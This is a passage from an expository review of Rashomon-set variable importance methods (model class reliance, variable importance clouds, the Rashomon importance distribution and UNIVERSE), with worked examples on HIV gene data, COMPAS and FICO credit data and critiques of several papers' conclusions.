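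The difference matters because analysts have begun to use the significance test to choose variables. A later clinical study, *Variable importance analysis with interpretable machine learning for fair risk prediction*, used a non-significant result to justify leaving race out of a risk model. Ning, Liu and Liu (2022) extended the method beyond regression in *Shapley variable importance cloud for machine learning models*.

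### Interactions between variables

Li and colleagues object that a cloud of single-variable reliances doesn't show how variables act in combination. Their interaction score for a pair is the rise in loss when both variables are shuffled together, minus the rises when each is shuffled alone. Computing it for many good models gives a cloud of interaction scores. In the reoffending data, they found that models could increase the interaction between prior record and juvenile record about as much as that between prior record and the current charge, but the increase for the charge raised the loss more.

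However, correlation between the variables also affects the score. For the average of X1 and X2, shuffling both copies together raises the loss by 2, and shuffling either alone raises it by 0.5. The score is therefore 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, even though this model only adds its two inputs and contains no interaction.

Their comparison with Dong and Rudin's cloud is hard to interpret. Using what they describe as the same data, logistic model and tolerance, they found wider ranges of importance for five of the six variables. But their range for juvenile record, 1.28 to 1.39, does not overlap with the cloud's range of 0.99 to 1.10. A more thorough search should extend a range rather than move it, so the two calculations probably differ in more than the search.

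### Sampling and drawing clouds with many variables

Their more informative comparison applied several sampling methods to one neural network. For the interaction of age and race, a search that pushed the network toward the edge of the tolerance found a range about 200 times as wide as retraining from different random starting points did. Looking only at the models that training produces can therefore make importance seem far more settled than it is.

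Random draws also cover less of the set as the number of variables grows. In their image experiment, Dong and Rudin trained logistic regressions to tell dogs from cats using 61 features from VGG16, an existing image-recognition network, and sampled 417 good models. Features that were important in some of these models mattered little in others. But among 417 points drawn evenly from a 61-dimensional ellipsoid, the farthest in any given direction typically gets only a little more than a third of the way to the edge. With the seven coefficients of the reoffending models, it would get about four fifths of the way. Strong correlations make sampling harder still. On the intensive-care data, Ning and colleagues found it easier to reach varied models with their own sampling method than with the ellipsoid.

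A small sample may still be enough for an overall ranking. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared variable rankings from the best 100 trees with rankings from at least 10,000. On a data set about bank customers, the agreement was 0.64 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (same order), compared with −0.22 for the single best tree. This result applies to rankings pooled over many trees, and finding the extremes of a cloud requires a wider search. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) proposes searching for a small number of good models whose variable importances differ as much as possible.

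With 61 features there are 1,830 pairs, so even a complete cloud would be hard to read. *VAR*, a visual tool from 2025, adds color to Dong and Rudin's scatter plots so that a panel can show a third quantity for each model. It can also color the space between the points by interpolation, which makes broad patterns easier to see but may suggest models where none exist. Its two case studies, on 152 trees for credit risk and 32 for reoffending, plotted accuracy and tree size instead of variable importance. Five experts who tried the tool liked switching between the two views and complained most often about overlapping points. The dashboard in *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) instead lists the top three features of each good model. The list is easier to read, but it doesn't show how much reliance on one feature falls as reliance on another rises.

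## Rashomon importance distributions: allowing for sampling noise as well (2022–2026)

Until 2022, nobody could list every good model in a flexible class, so ranges and clouds were often computed from samples or bounds. That year Rudin and co-authors released TreeFARMS, an algorithm that lists every good decision tree up to a chosen depth. It scores a tree by the share of cases it gets wrong plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. It builds trees one question at a time and drops any partial tree that cannot end up within a set tolerance of the best score. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, call it the first algorithm to find all good models in a nontrivial class. With a complete list, an analyst can report the lowest and highest reliance on a variable and how many good trees lie in between.

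Complete lists also showed that both earlier tools can give very different results on different samples. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrapped datasets from a dataset of 124 cases and listed the good trees for each. Some datasets had ten good trees, and others had more than ten thousand. Model class reliance (MCR) was also unstable. On the difference scale, where 0 means no reliance, the MCR range for the variable X2 was −0.1 to 0.33 in one dataset and 0.33 to 0.36 in another. The first range suggests that a good tree can ignore X2, and the second that every good tree needs it. Two researchers with slightly different samples could therefore reach opposite conclusions, even if both had examined every good tree.

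### Averaging over resampled data

The Rashomon importance distribution (RID) combines the good models of many such datasets. An analyst computes it for a variable j in four steps:

1. Draw B bootstrapped datasets, each with as many cases as the original.
2. For each dataset D_b, find the set R_b of all models whose loss on D_b is within ε of the lowest loss.
3. Measure the importance of variable j to every model in R_b, using D_b. Call it φ_j(f, D_b) for a model f.
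4. For any value k, find the share of models in R_b with an importance of at most k, and average this share over the B datasets.

In symbols, the estimate is

RID_j(k) = (1/B) × the sum, over all B datasets, of |{f in R_b : φ_j(f, D_b) ≤ k}| / |R_b|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of models in". For a continuous class, such as linear models, volume in the space of coefficients replaces the number of models. The result is a full distribution, from which an analyst can read off an average, a median or the probability that the importance is above zero. The method works with any importance measure that has a limited range, including conditional reliance.

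RID gives every dataset the same weight, however many good models it has. Suppose X2 has importance above 0.3 in all ten good trees of one dataset and in 2,000 of the 10,000 good trees of another. RID would average 100 and 20 percent, giving a 60 percent probability that the importance is above 0.3. Pooling all the trees would give about 20 percent, because nearly all of them come from the second dataset.

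Fisher and colleagues had already bootstrapped both ends of their range. But a single unusual model can determine either end, whereas a distribution shows whether such models are rare.

Donnelly and colleagues also prove how many resamples are enough. To estimate RID at a given k to within t, with probability at least 1 − δ, an analyst needs

B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Keeping the error within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence requires 738 resamples. The paper pairs 471 resamples with an error of 0.075 at 90 percent confidence, but by the formula 267 are enough for that, and 471 are enough for 99 percent confidence at the same error. The bound covers only the error from stopping after B resamples. More resamples do not help if the original 124 cases are unrepresentative.

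### Tests with a known answer

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated processes in which they knew which variables mattered. In the first test, each method had to pick out the irrelevant variables, given how many there were. RID made no mistakes, but neither did three measures based on random forests or the average of the variable importance cloud (VIC).

In the second, harder test, each method used one training dataset to produce an interval for each variable's importance. The researchers then generated 500 new datasets, used the true process as the prediction model, and checked how often that model's reliance on each variable fell inside the interval. RID's intervals contained it 95 percent of the time. Each of the other methods missed it almost every time for at least one variable. RID's intervals were about as wide as the others', so its better coverage did not come from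 using wider intervals.

A supplementary run repeated the test for RID and VIC at the original tolerance and at tolerances a quarter lower and a quarter higher. The table gives the range of results.

| Process | Training cases | Contained by RID's interval | Contained by VIC's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 1,000 | 90–91% | 83–90% |
| Friedman | 200 | 87–89% | 61–76% |
| Monk 1 (no noise) | 124 | 100% | 100% |
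| Monk 3 | 124 | 99–100% | 75–79% |

RID had its largest advantage on the two small, noisy datasets, where resampling should matter most. It was also less sensitive to the choice of tolerance.

For a third test, the researchers generated 50 datasets from each process and compared the intervals in pairs, measuring overlap as the length two intervals shared divided by the total length they covered. On the noisy processes, the median overlap was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both MCR and VIC. For some variables, MCR and VIC gave intervals that did not overlap at all, which never happened with RID.

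The tests show that RID copes with noise, but not how it handles variables that can replace each other, because all four processes generate their variables independently of one another.

### Genes and HIV

HIV can lie dormant in a patient's cells, and researchers are looking for genes they could target to reactivate it. Donnelly and colleagues, including Edward Browne of the University of North Carolina's Department of Medicine, used data on 74,031 infected cells from two donors. They kept the 7,307 cells with a high HIV load and an equal number of others, 14,614 in all. They selected the 100 variables that individually best separated the two groups, each describing gene activity or DNA packaging.

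They computed RID from 738 resamples, using trees with at most three questions in a row. Each resample took about 52 minutes, so one machine would have needed almost four weeks. The gene LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4 percent probability that its importance was above zero. The authors knew of no earlier work connecting it with HIV, but another study had found that it can enhance Epstein–Barr virus infection by activating NF-κB, a protein complex that also regulates HIV. Three other genes near the top, PDE4D, HNRNPA2B1 and MALAT1, already had known links to HIV, which makes the ranking more credible.

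The 78.4 percent is the average share of good trees in which shuffling LINC00486 raised the loss at all, not the probability that the gene affects HIV. The paper treats the result as evidence that the gene is "necessary for good models", but its figures contradict this. In 96.2 percent of the resamples, the gene's MCR included zero, so at least one good tree did not benefit from the gene, even though RID shows that most good trees use it.

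The study cannot establish cause either, since the gene might increase HIV activity, the virus might switch on the gene, or both might respond to something else in the cell. Resampling cells from only two donors also gives little information about variation between people. The results are useful for choosing what to test next, because laboratory experiments on a gene's function cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor and RID gave most of the 100 variables very low importance.

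### Equal loss, unequal importance

Donnelly and colleagues prove that RID approaches a variable's importance in the true data-generating process, assuming that models with nearly the same loss as the true process also give variables nearly the same importance. The two duplicate predictors violate this assumption. Suppose that X1 produces Y and X2 is only a copy of X1. On the difference scale, the true process has a reliance of 2 on X1 and 0 on X2. A model with weight w on X1 and 1 − w on X2 has the same loss as the true process, but its reliance on X1 is 2w². If the good models are spread evenly between w = 0 and w = 1, half of them have a reliance on X1 below 0.5, and the average is 2/3, with an identical distribution for X2.

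Neither more resamples nor more data would help, because the two columns are always identical. RID would give a very stable answer that is wrong for both variables. Conditional reliance would restore the assumption, because it is 0 for both copies in every model, but the analyst would not learn which copy mattered.

The supplement proves the assumption in two cases. In the first, the true process is a linear regression, the analyst searches linear regressions, and a variable's importance is its coefficient. The second case extends the same argument to additive models, with a coefficient for each band of a variable's values. The proof requires unlimited data and a set of good models that shrinks to only the true model as the tolerance falls to zero. When variables are duplicated, the set shrinks to a line of models instead. The proofs also don't cover decision trees with permutation importance,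 the combination used in the HIV study, so the assumption there rests on the simulations.

### Trees that look different but predict the same

RID gives equal weight to every good model from the same dataset, so its result depends on what counts as a separate model. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025), McTavish, Boner and colleagues, including Donnelly and Rudin, found that TreeFARMS lists many trees more than once in different forms. For example, a tree that predicts "yes" only when X1 and X2 are both true can split on either X1 or X2 first. The two versions make the same prediction for every possible case, but TreeFARMS counts them as two trees.

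| Dataset | Good trees | After removing trivial repeats | Trees that predict differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupons | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Only 8 to 20 percent of the good trees were distinct. Permutation importance depends only on predictions, so it is the same for every version of a tree, but counting each version separately distorts the weights. Suppose that one good tree ignores a variable and can take one form, while another uses it and can take four. RID would give an 80 percent probability that the variable's importance is above zero, although only one of the two distinct trees uses it. The HIV study came before this correction, so its 78.4 percent may be too high or too low.

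McTavish and colleagues identify repeats by converting each tree into the shortest equivalent logical formula and comparing the formulas. In *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2025) prove that this can take exponentially long for some trees. Because a tree may have several shortest formulas, the method can also miss repeats if the software does not make its choices in the same order every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev offer faster algorithms that avoid both problems. McTavish and colleagues point out that speed matters less for the small trees in these studies.

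Removing repeats leaves open how to weight the remaining models. Two trees that disagree about one rare kind of case still count as two, and trees can use a variable with many possible cut-off points in more ways than a yes-or-no variable. In the duplicate example, spreading the models evenly over w gives a median reliance of 0.5 on X1, but spreading them evenly over w² gives a median of 1. The data give no reason to prefer either choice. MCR avoids this problem because listing a model twice does not change the lowest or highest value.

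### How many trees are enough

Computing RID requires listing all the good trees hundreds of times. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, by a group at Delft University of Technology, introduced an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst and is up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. An analyst can stop it after any number of trees, so the group tested how many trees are needed to rank variables. They compared rankings with those from the best 10,000 trees on 29 datasets, using 20 bootstrapped versions of each.

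With only the best tree, the rankings agreed well (at least 0.7, where 1 means the same order) on 5 of the 29 datasets. That number rose to 17 with 100 trees. The five most important variables were easier to identify. They largely matched on 19 datasets with one tree and on 26 with 100. On HTRU2, the top five from 100 trees matched perfectly, although agreement over the whole ranking was only 0.21.

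One hundred trees may therefore be enough to find the leading variables. But the Delft group measured importance by removing a variable and listing the trees again, so two duplicate variables would both rank low.

### Variables that nobody measured

Even a perfect list of good models covers only the variables in the data. If an analyst in the duplicate example had recorded X2 but not X1, every good model would rely on X2. In October 2025, Donnelly, Rudin and co-authors proposed a method for this problem in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. The method, UNIVERSE, gives a range for a variable's importance in the true process, including the parts that depend on unmeasured variables.

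This approach treats the true process as a collection of simpler models. Let U stand for everything unmeasured. For any fixed value u, the true process becomes a model f_u that uses only the measured variables. If income is the missing variable in a loan dataset, each income level has its own model. The analyst does not know these models but assumes that they all belong to the model class and that each has a loss of at most ε_unobs when applied to everyone in the data. Under these assumptions, a list of all models in the class within that limit contains every f_u.

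With a finite sample, the analyst raises the limit to allow for chance and for the penalty on leaves. The final range is

from (lowest reliance on the list) − τ − α to (highest reliance on the list) + τ + α.

Here the margin α allows for sampling error in each model's reliance, and the margin τ allows for a model's reliance on a variable to differ between people with a given value of U and everyone else. UNIVERSE returns to reporting a range instead of a distribution, so there is no need to decide how to weight the models. However, the analyst must supply ε_unobs and τ, neither of which can be estimated from the data.

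To test the method, the authors split each of four real datasets in half, fitted a different small tree to each half, and replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions. They then hid which half each case came from. The ranges were meant to contain the true importance at least 80 percent of the time, and they did on all four datasets at every sample size tested, from 100 to 500,000. But the authors used the true values of ε_unobs and τ, which an analyst with real data can't know, so the test confirms only that the mathematics works when those values are right.

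Their case study used loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO. One variable, the External Risk Estimate, is itself a risk score, which banks often have to buy. Every near-optimal small tree relied on it. The best tree was wrong 29 percent of the time. When they raised ε_unobs to 32 percent, with τ set to 0, the range for the score reached zero. They conclude that other features "could easily replace" the score. This is an overstatement, because the analysis shows only that an unmeasured variable might make the score unnecessary and doesn't establish that such a variable exists.

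### Many good models and one black box

The same FICO data provide better evidence that lenders can do without the score, and this evidence does not depend on unmeasured variables. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model on 23 features and measured reliance as a ratio, where 1 means no reliance.

| Model | Accuracy | Reliance on External Risk Estimate | Reliance on recent credit inquiries | Reliance on share of revolving credit in use |
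|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1.15 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.23 |
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 1.01 | 1.08 | 1.00 |

The additive model was at least as accurate as the others but hardly used the External Risk Estimate. The claim that every good model must use this score therefore holds for a particular class of small trees, but not for good models in general.

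Rudin and colleagues see such variety as mostly beneficial and explain why noisy outcomes produce it. Complex models tend to fit the noise, so analysts do better with simpler classes, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best. On the FICO data, a tree with seven leaves reached about 72 percent accuracy. For such high-stakes decisions, they want interpretable models by default and write that "there is often no excuse to continue the use of black boxes." They allow exceptions, such as image tasks where nobody needs a reason for the result.

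A variable's importance across all good models does not explain how the model a lender already uses reached its decision, which is what a rejected applicant wants to know. The External Risk Estimate may well have mattered if the lender uses boosted trees, but probably did not if the lender uses the additive model. An auditor with access to the lender's model can directly measure how much it relies on a variable by shuffling that variable's values.

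An auditor without access to a model can only fit other models to its outputs. Rudin and colleagues warn that this loses the advantage of noisy data. A fixed model always gives the same output for the same inputs, so there may be few close approximations, and a simple one will generally be less faithful. For COMPAS, which auditors cannot access, a distribution like RID computed for its scores would show how typical good approximations use race, but the real formula may not be typical.
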